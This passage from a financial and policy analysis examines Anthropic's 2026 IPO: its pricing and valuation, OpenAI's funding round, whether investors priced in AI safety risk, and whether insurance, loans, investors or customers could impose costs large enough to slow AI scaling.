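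Critics thought the prospectus still played down the danger. Zvi noted that it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats the problem of controlling AI mostly as an ordinary business matter. He also concluded from the filing that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did. Chakravorti (2026) objected in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the company wrote at length about the risks to shareholders but said little about the risks to everyone else. He proposed a second kind of prospectus for AI.

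### Price and proceeds

On 18 November Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above the target range of $70 to $78. The shares opened the next day at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, 17 per cent above the offer price, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

Anthropic (2026) announced when the sale closed that the offering had raised $93.5 billion, with $91.6 billion going to the company and the rest to existing shareholders. Earlier reports of about $81 billion left out 147 million extra shares that the underwriters had an option to buy.

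AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC Partners bought a further $26 billion of shares privately at the same price. Several sell chips or computing power to AI developers, so they can profit from Anthropic's growth even if its shares do badly. Their investments are therefore weaker evidence of what they thought about Anthropic's safety than a pension fund's would be.

The shares sold in the public offering ended their first day of trading worth about $16 billion more than buyers had paid. New shares often rise on their first day because underwriters tend to price them low enough to sell the whole issue. Even so, any discount buyers demanded for safety risk did not stop Anthropic from selling more shares than planned, at a higher price than it had indicated.

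### Why the expected valuation fell in October

The final price was well below what investors had expected earlier in the autumn.

| Time | Basis | Value of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| May | Last private funding round, before the incidents | $965 billion |
| Before the public filing | Expectation reported with the draft prospectus | About $2 trillion |
| Late October | Estimates by some current and potential investors | About $1.5 trillion |
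| Early November | Range that potential buyers discussed | $1.2–1.3 trillion |
| 18 November | Offering price of $83 | About $1.5 trillion |
| 19 November | First closing price of $97.17 | About $1.76 trillion |

The expected value dropped by about a quarter within a week in October. 24 Chasa's *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата* (2026), citing Reuters, linked the drop to doubts about whether huge investments in AI would pay off. In November, Інше ТВ's *ШІ-гіганта OpenAI оцінили у $1,25 трлн* (2026), citing Bloomberg, attributed the change in mood to investors' worries about excessive spending on infrastructure and new obstacles to building data centres after the US midterm elections.

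Neither account attributes the lower valuation to the July incidents or the warnings in the prospectus. Reuters' report on the draft had already publicised the warning about existential risk and still gave an expected valuation of about $2 trillion, so the warning alone doesn't seem to have caused the fall.

The wider market explains part of the drop in Anthropic's value from $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion. The Nasdaq, an index dominated by technology companies, had fallen more than 11 per cent since early October by the time Anthropic listed. If Anthropic's value normally moved one and a half times as much as the index, the index's decline alone would account for a fall of about 16 per cent, or roughly two-thirds of the drop. That multiple is an assumption, because Anthropic had no history of daily share prices from which to measure it.

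Anthropic's results may explain some of the rest. The company made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second, mainly because of expensive short-term computing contracts and the cost of matching donations. Revenue growth had also slowed. When the third-quarter revenue figure came out, Zvi estimated from prediction markets that Anthropic's expected value fell by only about 4 per cent, because people already knew it had been through a difficult period.

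Safety could have affected investors indirectly. WGCU reports that technology shares fell after the midterms because investors expected the new Congress to crack down on the industry. Incidents involving AI agents may have made tougher regulation more likely, but data centres were the more prominent election issue, and nobody has measured how much each contributed.

The estimates from October and early November also deserve less weight than the offering price. They came largely from unnamed people, some of whom hoped to buy shares and would benefit from a lower price. Around 7 November, reports based on Reuters still gave $1.5 trillion, while Bloomberg's sources were discussing $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion.

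### OpenAI's smaller funding round

OpenAI had more trouble raising money. It first sought at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, then cut its target to $15–20 billion. By 6 November it had received about $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн* later reported a total of $15 billion, citing CNBC.

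The reported reasons were again the fall in AI shares and the cost of infrastructure. OpenAI's finances may also have put investors off. Its third-quarter revenue rose by about 50 per cent to $10 billion, but its adjusted operating loss reached $10.9 billion. At that rate, $15 billion would cover about four months of losses.

SoftBank also paid OpenAI $10 billion on 1 October, after the summer's incidents. Arab48's *بمشاركة "سوفت بنك" و"إم جي إكس* (2026) explains that this was the last instalment of a $30 billion investment agreed earlier. SoftBank already had a stake of roughly 13 per cent to protect. The November round is better evidence of investor confidence, because it included new decisions made after the attack on Hugging Face.

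Comparing the two developers fairly requires subtracting the new money from each valuation. If investors put $100 billion into a company and then value it at $1.5 trillion, they have valued the existing business at $1.4 trillion.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Last valuation before the July incidents | $965 billion in May | $852 billion in March |
| Valuation in November, before new money | About $1.38 trillion | About $1.25 trillion |
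| Increase | About 43 per cent | About 47 per cent |

The OpenAI figure assumes that the $1.25 trillion valuation excludes the new money, as Journal du Net's *OpenAI lève 11 milliards de dollars pour une valorisation de 1 250 milliards* (2026) indicates. The Anthropic figure uses a valuation rounded to $1.5 trillion.

On these rough numbers, investors raised their valuations of the two companies by similar proportions. OpenAI's valuation shows no obvious extra penalty for the year's most notorious incident, although other differences between the companies could be masking one. For example, OpenAI's increase took about two months longer, and the companies had different revenue, losses and new products. Investors may also have marked down both companies because of incidents that affected the whole industry, and comparing the two would not reveal that.

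The incident may have harmed OpenAI more by delaying its stock-market listing. OpenAI had been on course to list in 2026, but WGCU reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the listing after the Hugging Face incident, probably until 2027. If the incident caused the delay, this would be the clearest case so far of a safety failure restricting a developer's access to capital. However, WGCU reports only the order of events, and Altman could also have waited because of the weak market or OpenAI's losses.

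As long as OpenAI remains private, it doesn't have to publish a prospectus like Anthropic's. A serious incident may therefore have delayed the document from which investors would have learned the most about the company's risks.

### Signs of due diligence on safety

The Securities Act of 1933 gave the 22 banks underwriting Anthropic's offering a strong legal reason to check what the company said about its testing, safeguards and July breaches. Buyers of a new issue can sue its underwriters if the registration statement contains a material misstatement, and the underwriters can defend themselves by showing that they made a reasonable investigation. The banks' questions remain private, so it isn't clear whether they examined the framework that Anthropic published under SB 53 or any confidential incident reports.

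Regulators did not check the safety claims for investors either. The cover of the prospectus carries the standard notice that the SEC has not judged whether the document is accurate or adequate.

Published analysis dealt mainly with control of Anthropic and its business prospects. Before the prospectus appeared, PitchBook (2026), a private-markets research firm, gave Anthropic 8.0 for governance. It said the score could end up anywhere between 5.5 and 8.5, depending on how much control Dario and Daniela Amodei would have, whether Anthropic had completed a planned conversion, and whether its Long-Term Benefit Trust would keep its status. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can choose a majority of its directors. The trust's role gives the score some connection to safety, but an analyst could answer all three questions without looking at how a model performed in tests.

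Analysts who spoke to WGCU discussed growth, a possible bubble and how fast businesses would adopt AI. Brad Gerstner, whose firm Altimeter Capital was an early investor, said the firm had asked for $5 billion of shares, the largest request in its 20-year history. He described this as a way to invest in AI applications while the firm was reducing its exposure to infrastructure. These brief public remarks come from people with their own interests and can't show what investors asked in private.

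Lenders have more to fear from a disaster than shareholders do, but there is little evidence of what they think about safety. Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one step below investment grade, and Zvi puts the yield on its junior debt at about 8.5 per cent. That yield compensates lenders for every default risk, so it doesn't isolate the risk of an AI accident. The default risk Anthropic described in its prospectus was a more ordinary one, that revenue might grow too slowly to cover its fixed computing bills.

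Voting gives outside shareholders almost no control. The founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, and the shares sold privately in November normally carry no votes. The founders could defeat a proposal for an independent safety audit, or a demand to release models faster, even if every other shareholder voted for it.

This arrangement protects Anthropic's safety work from investors who dislike it, but the protection depends on what the founders want. On the first day of trading, Dario Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to make sure models were safe, and not to "bend to either business nor political pressure". Zvi read the prospectus as promising less.

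Investors have the most influence before they invest. If they sell later, the share price falls, but Anthropic keeps the $91.6 billion it received. A low share price would hurt Anthropic the next time it sold shares or used them to pay staff. It already held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so it may not need new shareholders for some time, though its computing commitments are much larger.

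### How a safety statement could lead to a securities suit

Securities law could make a false safety statement far more expensive than SB 53 does, at least for a listed developer. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. Suppose the prospectus says that Anthropic tests every model in an isolated environment, and the share price drops from $83 to $75 when it emerges that staff often skipped this step. Buyers in the offering would have lost $8 on each of 1.127 billion shares, or about $9 billion in total.

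Those buyers would have to show that the statement was materially false, but not that Anthropic meant to deceive them. The company could reduce the damages by showing that other news caused part of the fall. The $9 billion is therefore an upper limit for this example, not a forecast.

A false statement that appears only in a safety framework on the company's website is harder to use. Investors would normally bring a fraud claim under a different rule, SEC Rule 10b-5, and would have to prove several things:

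- The statement was materially false or misleading.
- The company knew this or was reckless about it.
- Investors relied on the statement when they traded.
- The truth caused their loss when it came out.

For widely traded shares, courts usually presume that investors relied on the market price, which should reflect the company's public statements. The company can rebut this by showing that a disputed statement never affected the price. If investors ignore safety frameworks, a developer could use that in its defence. In a 2021 case involving Goldman Sachs, the US Supreme Court told judges to consider how generic a statement is when deciding whether it affected the price. A promise to "take safety seriously" is therefore a much weaker basis for a claim than a promise to run a named test before every release.

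Investors in a private developer can also sue for fraud. They have no market price to rely on, so each would usually have to show that it relied on the statement itself. Asking the developer in a questionnaire to confirm its safety framework would help, because it leaves a record that the investor read the framework and cared about the answer.

Firm promises are therefore the most useful for both safety and litigation, and developers have some reason to avoid them. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its pledge to pause development under certain conditions with a more flexible approach, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. An executive said it made little sense to bind the company while competitors raced ahead. There is no evidence that the coming share sale influenced the decision, but the change left shareholders with one fewer clear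 promise to enforce.

Anthropic's shares have traded only since 19 November, so shareholders have had almost no time to find a false statement and lose money because of it. Anthropic also disclosed its July breaches in the prospectus, which makes it harder to accuse the company of presenting a risk as hypothetical after it had happened, as the SEC accused Facebook of doing.

California's case against OpenAI will test some of the same kinds of evidence under different laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI's promises about safety and security were deceptive. He is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, a claim about harm to the community. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports OpenAI's response that the state has singled it out over a problem every major AI developer has identified. No court has yet ruled on the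 allegations.

The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would pay $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The total would be much larger if the court counted each person misled by a false statement as a violation. Bonta is also asking the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the alleged misconduct, which could affect its value more than the penalties. If the case makes internal safety records public, investors could use them in their own claims.

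### Did investors ignore the warnings?

The simplest explanation for Anthropic's successful offering is that buyers disregarded the warnings. Jay Ritter, a specialist in share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that prospectuses always contain long lists of dangers. Zvi found much of Anthropic's prospectus technical and repetitive. A fund manager who has read hundreds of risk sections might reasonably skim another 93 pages. But newspapers and broadcasters widely reported the warning about existential risk, so professional buyers almost certainly knew about it.

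Investors may instead have taken the danger into account and still found the shares attractive. If they believed there was a 2 per cent chance that an AI catastrophe would make the shares worthless, shares otherwise worth $84.69 would be worth $83 to them. That $1.69 discount is much smaller than the $8 spread of Anthropic's own price range, so nobody could detect it from the price. A high valuation is therefore compatible with a modest fear of catastrophe.

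Investors could also have believed the warnings and concluded that most of the harm would fall on other people. A shareholder can lose no more than the investment, however much damage the company does. Human extinction would make every other investment worthless too, so an investor would gain nothing by choosing safer shares. Zvi observes that Anthropic's stock and bonds would "perform identically" if AI killed everyone. On this view, even perfect disclosure of an existential risk would barely lower a developer's share price.

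The warnings may have helped attract some investors. Boston 25 News suggests that the combination of enormous risk and potential is, in some ways, Anthropic's main selling point. A company that says its product is powerful enough to threaten humanity is also telling investors that it could be extremely valuable.

Researchers could separate the main explanations by watching how Anthropic's shares respond to particular kinds of news.

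| Explanation | An audit finds greater danger to outsiders, with no change in liability | A court makes developers pay for more of the harm they cause |
|---|---|---|
| Investors ignore the danger | Little change | Little change |
| Investors price the danger as a cost to the company | Shares fall | Shares fall |
| Investors expect others to bear the losses | Little change | Shares fall |

A large and unexpected audit finding would make the best test, because a small fall in the share price would be hard to distinguish from its normal daily movements. Researchers would also have to exclude findings likely to drive away customers, since those would lower the share price under any of the explanations. The amendment of 2 November is a poor test even with prediction-market prices, because Anthropic published its new safety warning and its quarterly loss on the same day.

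Investors' records would be more direct evidence. An investment memo might show that a fund had estimated the chance of a catastrophe and reduced its offer, or that it had asked about safety and decided that others would bear any losses. Lawsuits sometimes make such documents public, and a fund could also publish its questions voluntarily. Until some of these records appear, the offering price shows that the warnings did not stop investors from financing Anthropic, but it does not show why.

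## How large a cost would have to be to slow scaling

The accounts Anthropic published for its share sale let readers compare the costs that insurers, lenders, investors and customers could impose on a developer with its spending on computing power.

### What Anthropic holds and spends

Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, almost the same as in June, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). Its November share sales raised another $117.6 billion before fees. The total is roughly $250 billion, minus whatever it has spent since September.

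Anthropic earned $16.96 billion in revenue in the third quarter and spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). The $5 billion figure in some reports covers only the capacity Anthropic bought under short-term contracts, which cost more than multi-year ones. At the third quarter's pace, computing and infrastructure would cost $39.6 billion a year, or about $108 million a day.

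Anthropic has commitments of about $69.8 billion due in the 12 months after 30 September, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. That is 76 per cent more than Anthropic would spend in a year at its third-quarter pace, so it has already signed contracts for a large part of its future scaling.

### Why reports of its commitments differ

News reports have put Anthropic's computing commitments at about $450 billion, $800 billion and $900 billion. These totals come from different versions of the prospectus and count different things.

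| Total | Where it comes from | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| About $450 billion | October draft | Cloud agreements over seven to ten years, mostly impossible to cancel |
| $782–807 billion | Reporters' sums from the public filing of 26 October | Named deals, mixing minimums, maximums and estimates |
| $895.4 billion | Amended filing of 2 November | Anthropic's own total, with payments running to 2045 |

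The $450 billion figure is the least clear. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* (2026) lists agreements with Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Broadcom and two smaller cloud companies as part of it, but those agreements add up to about $498 billion, so the figure can't include all of them in full.

Anthropic left its total blank in the October filing, so reporters added up the deals. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reached $782–807 billion by including two arrangements without fixed prices, one for Google's chips and one for AMD's. Anthropic's total of $895.4 billion excludes both. According to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026), Anthropic estimates that such arrangements could cost another $150–175 billion, which would bring the total to more than $1 trillion.

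About $447.5 billion of the $895.4 billion falls before the end of 2030. That is close to the $450 billion in the October draft, but the draft's figure covered selected contracts over a longer period. The amended filing also has a table of contractual obligations totaling only $320.0 billion. The difference is probably mostly leases that have not yet begun.

The contracts also vary in how firmly they bind Anthropic. It must pay Google and Amazon agreed minimums even if it uses less, but it can cancel its deal of up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX's AI unit on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027. At full delivery that deal costs about $3.1 billion a month, nearly as much as all of Anthropic's computing cost in the third quarter, so cancelling it would be an obvious first step if Anthropic needed to save money quickly.

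### What each group could cost Anthropic

The table converts five possible costs into computing time at the third-quarter pace. The percentages and the amount of debt are assumptions, not estimates of how investors, insurers or enterprise customers would react to a poor safety disclosure.

| Source of the cost | Assumption | Cost | Equivalent computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | One maximum fine under SB 53 | $1 million | 13 minutes |
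| Insurers | $1 billion policy with a premium of 10 per cent of the limit | $100 million a year | 22 hours |
| Lenders | One percentage point more interest on $92 billion | $920 million a year | 9 days |
| Customers | 10 per cent less revenue for a quarter | $1.7 billion | 16 days |
| Shareholders | 10 per cent lower price in the public offering | $9.2 billion, once | 85 days |

Commercial insurers would run out of cover to sell before the premium became a serious burden. The premium is about 0.25 per cent of Anthropic's annual computing bill. For it to reach 10 per cent, Anthropic would have to buy about $40 billion of cover at the same rate, twice what Trout thinks commercial insurers could provide for one company.

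The calculation assumes that Anthropic borrows all of the $92 billion it could borrow under existing arrangements. The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026) describes a $15 billion credit line from banks and options to borrow $77 billion from Amazon, Broadcom and Google.

The loss from a lower share price is the largest, but it assumes that Anthropic sells the same number of shares. Anthropic could instead have raised the full $91.6 billion at $74.70 a share by selling about 123 million more shares, which is about 0.7 per cent of the company at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Existing owners would have borne the cost through a slightly smaller stake, and the computing budget would not have changed.

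Losing 10 per cent of the quarter's revenue, or $1.7 billion, would cost Anthropic the equivalent of 17 per cent of its computing bill for the quarter. The net loss would be smaller, because Anthropic would also save money. Tom's Hardware estimates that in the first half of 2026 the company kept about 66 cents of each dollar of revenue after the costs of serving customers, partner fees and marketing. If all those costs fell in proportion to sales, the net loss would be about $1.1 billion.

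### Why these costs need not slow scaling

Anthropic could pay any of these costs from its reserves. Using less computing capacity would save little at first, because many of its contracts require payment even for capacity it doesn't use.

Losing customers would leave Anthropic with less money, but it could temporarily free a little computing power for research. Anthropic treats its computing power as one shared pool, and serving customers took at most 27 per cent of it in the first half of 2026. If 10 per cent of that work disappeared, up to 2.7 per cent of the pool would become available for training new models.

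Other customers might also replace those who leave. Anthropic says that demand for its models has consistently exceeded its available computing power. But Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the possibility that demand for its products is close to saturation, which would make lost customers harder to replace.

Customers who leave one developer would probably take their money to another. If a bank moves $100 million of spending from Anthropic to OpenAI because it prefers OpenAI's safety record, Anthropic has a reason to improve, but the two companies' combined revenue stays the same.

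Computing power can move between companies too. If Anthropic gave up chips it rents, their owner could offer them to a competitor. This would be easier with Nvidia's chips than with Google's, which fewer companies can use, according to a KBRA credit analyst cited in UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026).

A cost would slow scaling across the industry only if it fell on all the leading developers or reduced total demand for AI. A cost that fell only on careless developers could still make AI safer by moving business to careful ones, even if the industry grew just as fast.

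### How large a loss would exhaust the reserves

A rough budget shows how much revenue Anthropic could lose and still pay for the commitments due by the end of 2030. It assumes that revenue stays at October's annual rate of $81 billion and that non-computing costs stay at 27 per cent of revenue, their share in the third quarter under the company's adjusted figures.

| October 2026 to December 2030 | Amount |
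|---|---|
| Cash and short-term investments at the start | $132 billion |
| November share sales, before fees | $118 billion |
| Revenue | $344 billion |
| Costs other than computing | −$93 billion |
| Computing commitments | −$448 billion |
| Remainder | $53 billion |

On these assumptions, customers would have to spend about a fifth less for more than four years before the remainder reached zero. The calculation leaves out new borrowing, interest, taxes and any computing power Anthropic buys beyond its existing commitments. It also includes the full cost of the SpaceX deal, although cancelling early could save tens of billions of dollars.

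Managers would cut back long before the money ran out, partly because almost as much again falls due after 2030. Missing payments could also set off a crisis, because Broadcom finances and leases chips to Anthropic, and certain defaults could make much of the lease debt due immediately, according to Business Standard's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 bn to lease its chips*. Those defaults could also stop Anthropic from using Broadcom's loan to pay that debt. Fixed contracts therefore protect scaling from a small loss but make a large loss more dangerous.

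Slower growth could do more damage than losing existing customers. If Anthropic would otherwise have doubled its annual revenue from $81 billion to $162 billion, and safety worries cut that growth to 50 per cent, its revenue would be about $40 billion a year lower. That is as much as a year of computing at its third-quarter rate of spending. Anthropic usually books computing power 12 to 18 months ahead, so the first effect would be fewer new computing contracts.

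Safety problems can also slow a developer directly. Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Training, research and internal use take about two-thirds of Anthropic's computing power. If all three stopped for two weeks, about $1 billion of computing would go unused, ten times the annual insurance premium in the example. The company would probably move some of the machines to other work, but the lost research time could still matter.

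### What could turn a price into a limit

A developer can pay a higher price and carry on, but a limit stops it from building, releasing or financing a model until it meets a condition. Four developments could turn market pressure into a limit.

| Possible limit | Who could bring it about | Closest existing example |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance that nobody will sell | Lawmakers | Trout's proposal for compulsory catastrophe cover |
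| Loans that depend on safety | Banks, bondholders and suppliers that lend | Loans that depend on credit ratings and revenue |
| A capital market closed to developers | Investors, acting separately after a disaster | OpenAI's postponed listing |
| A joint refusal to buy | Large companies or governments | The 2026 talks on data retention |

#### Compulsory insurance

At a premium of 10 per cent, the $2 billion of cover in Trout's proposal would cost $200 million a year, which a large developer could easily afford. Insurers probably could not supply $50 billion of cover. If the law required that much and allowed no alternative, the requirement would act as a ban. Iranian oil exports fell in a similar way when tankers lost the insurance that ports required.

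Neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires developers to carry insurance. If lawmakers added a requirement, they would have to decide what happens when insurers refuse to cover a developer. They could let developers set aside their own money, which Anthropic could do more easily than a smaller company, or have the state insure them. Under either option, developers that couldn't get private insurance would face an added cost rather than a limit on scaling.

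#### Loan terms

Lenders already attach conditions to Anthropic's debt. The interest on its bank credit line depends on its credit rating, and the banks will release certain guarantees if two of the three main rating agencies rate it investment grade. Broadcom's loan of up to $42 billion normally carries 9 per cent interest, rising to 13 per cent if Anthropic misses revenue targets. If Anthropic had borrowed the full amount, missing the targets would add about $1.7 billion a year to its interest bill.

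The same kind of contract could include safety terms. A bank could charge an extra percentage point of interest until an outside auditor confirms that the developer has fixed a serious safety problem. On a $15 billion loan, that would cost $150 million a year. Refusing to lend any more until then would come closer to limiting scaling, though Anthropic could spend its reserves instead. The published terms cover credit, revenue and equipment, but not safety.

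Supplier guarantees give lenders less reason to ask about safety. In October Broadcom announced a $63 billion deal in which banks and the investment firm Blackstone finance chips for Anthropic to lease. If Anthropic stops paying and the chips sell for less than 72.5 per cent of the outstanding debt, Broadcom covers the shortfall up to that level. If the outstanding debt were $10 billion and the chips sold for $4 billion, Broadcom would pay $3.25 billion and the lenders would lose $2.75 billion. Broadcom could owe up to about $43 billion, so it has a strong reason to ask how an AI accident might affect Anthropic's ability to pay, but it also profits from selling more chips.

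Lenders can still refuse to lend to an AI company. Semafor's *Anthropic resists sharing financial info with lenders, sources say* reports that some refused to buy part of a $4.6 billion debt issue without Broadcom's guarantee because Anthropic had not given them a detailed look at its finances. Lenders could treat missing safety information the same way.

#### A closed capital market

After a disaster, investors might refuse to finance any frontier developer. Anthropic could continue for some time on its reserves, but OpenAI would be more exposed because its operating losses are much larger.

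Anthropic's suppliers also depend on borrowed money. Anthropic warned investors that if its partners lose access to financing, the capacity they have promised "may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered". Lenders could therefore slow Anthropic by refusing credit to the companies that buy chips for it, even if Anthropic itself had plenty of cash.

In November, large bond investors already expected the main rating agencies to put Anthropic's debt one or two notches below investment grade, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Potential Bond Issues May Be Rated Junk Despite $1.1 Trillion Valuation*. Anthropic would then have to borrow in the US junk bond market, worth about $1.7 trillion, instead of the $8.6 trillion investment-grade market. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s $900 billion AI spending plan raises junk bond fears* (2026) adds that pension funds and insurers often cannot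 buy junk bonds and that some junior debt linked to Anthropic had traded at yields above 10 per cent. Both reports attribute investors' caution to the company's spending and uncertain profits, not to safety.

A disaster would probably also bring government restrictions and lost customers, so it would be hard to tell how much of any slowdown came from investors. Investors might also withhold funding only temporarily, unless they concluded that developers would have to pay for future disasters.

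#### Large buyers acting together

Anthropic's five largest customers provide a quarter of its revenue. In the rough budget, losing that revenue without replacing it would use up the remaining money by 2030. These customers could therefore impose safety conditions together, but only if they were willing to stop buying.

They would also have to apply the same condition to every frontier developer, or the spending would move to a rival. Each company that negotiated over data retention was protecting its own data, but a group that demanded protection against catastrophes would bear the cost of switching mainly for other people's benefit. Companies that agreed not to buy from a supplier might also face questions under competition law.

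Governments could avoid some of these problems by setting one safety condition for all their AI purchases, although the Pentagon used its buying power to press Anthropic for fewer restrictions.

### When insurance and confidence speed up growth

Insurance could help developers grow faster by reassuring businesses that worry about AI errors. If buying the $1 billion policy raised Anthropic's revenue by 5 per cent, the gain would be about $3.4 billion a year at the third-quarter pace, or 34 times the premium. The 5 per cent is an assumption, but even a much smaller increase would more than cover the premium.

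Investor confidence has a more visible effect. The $117.6 billion that Anthropic received in November would pay for almost three years of computing at its third-quarter rate of spending. Its suppliers have reasons to help keep it funded. Anthropic and OpenAI accounted for about half of the $2 trillion in orders that four large cloud companies had yet to fulfil, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic commits 200 billion to Google Cloud over five years*. If either developer stopped growing, its suppliers could lose sales they have already promised their own investors.

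Convincing safety disclosures could add to this confidence. If they persuaded rating agencies that a costly accident was less likely, a developer might borrow more cheaply and build faster. Insurance companies are among the main buyers of investment-grade bonds, so a better rating could let Anthropic borrow from the industry that is excluding AI losses from its policies.
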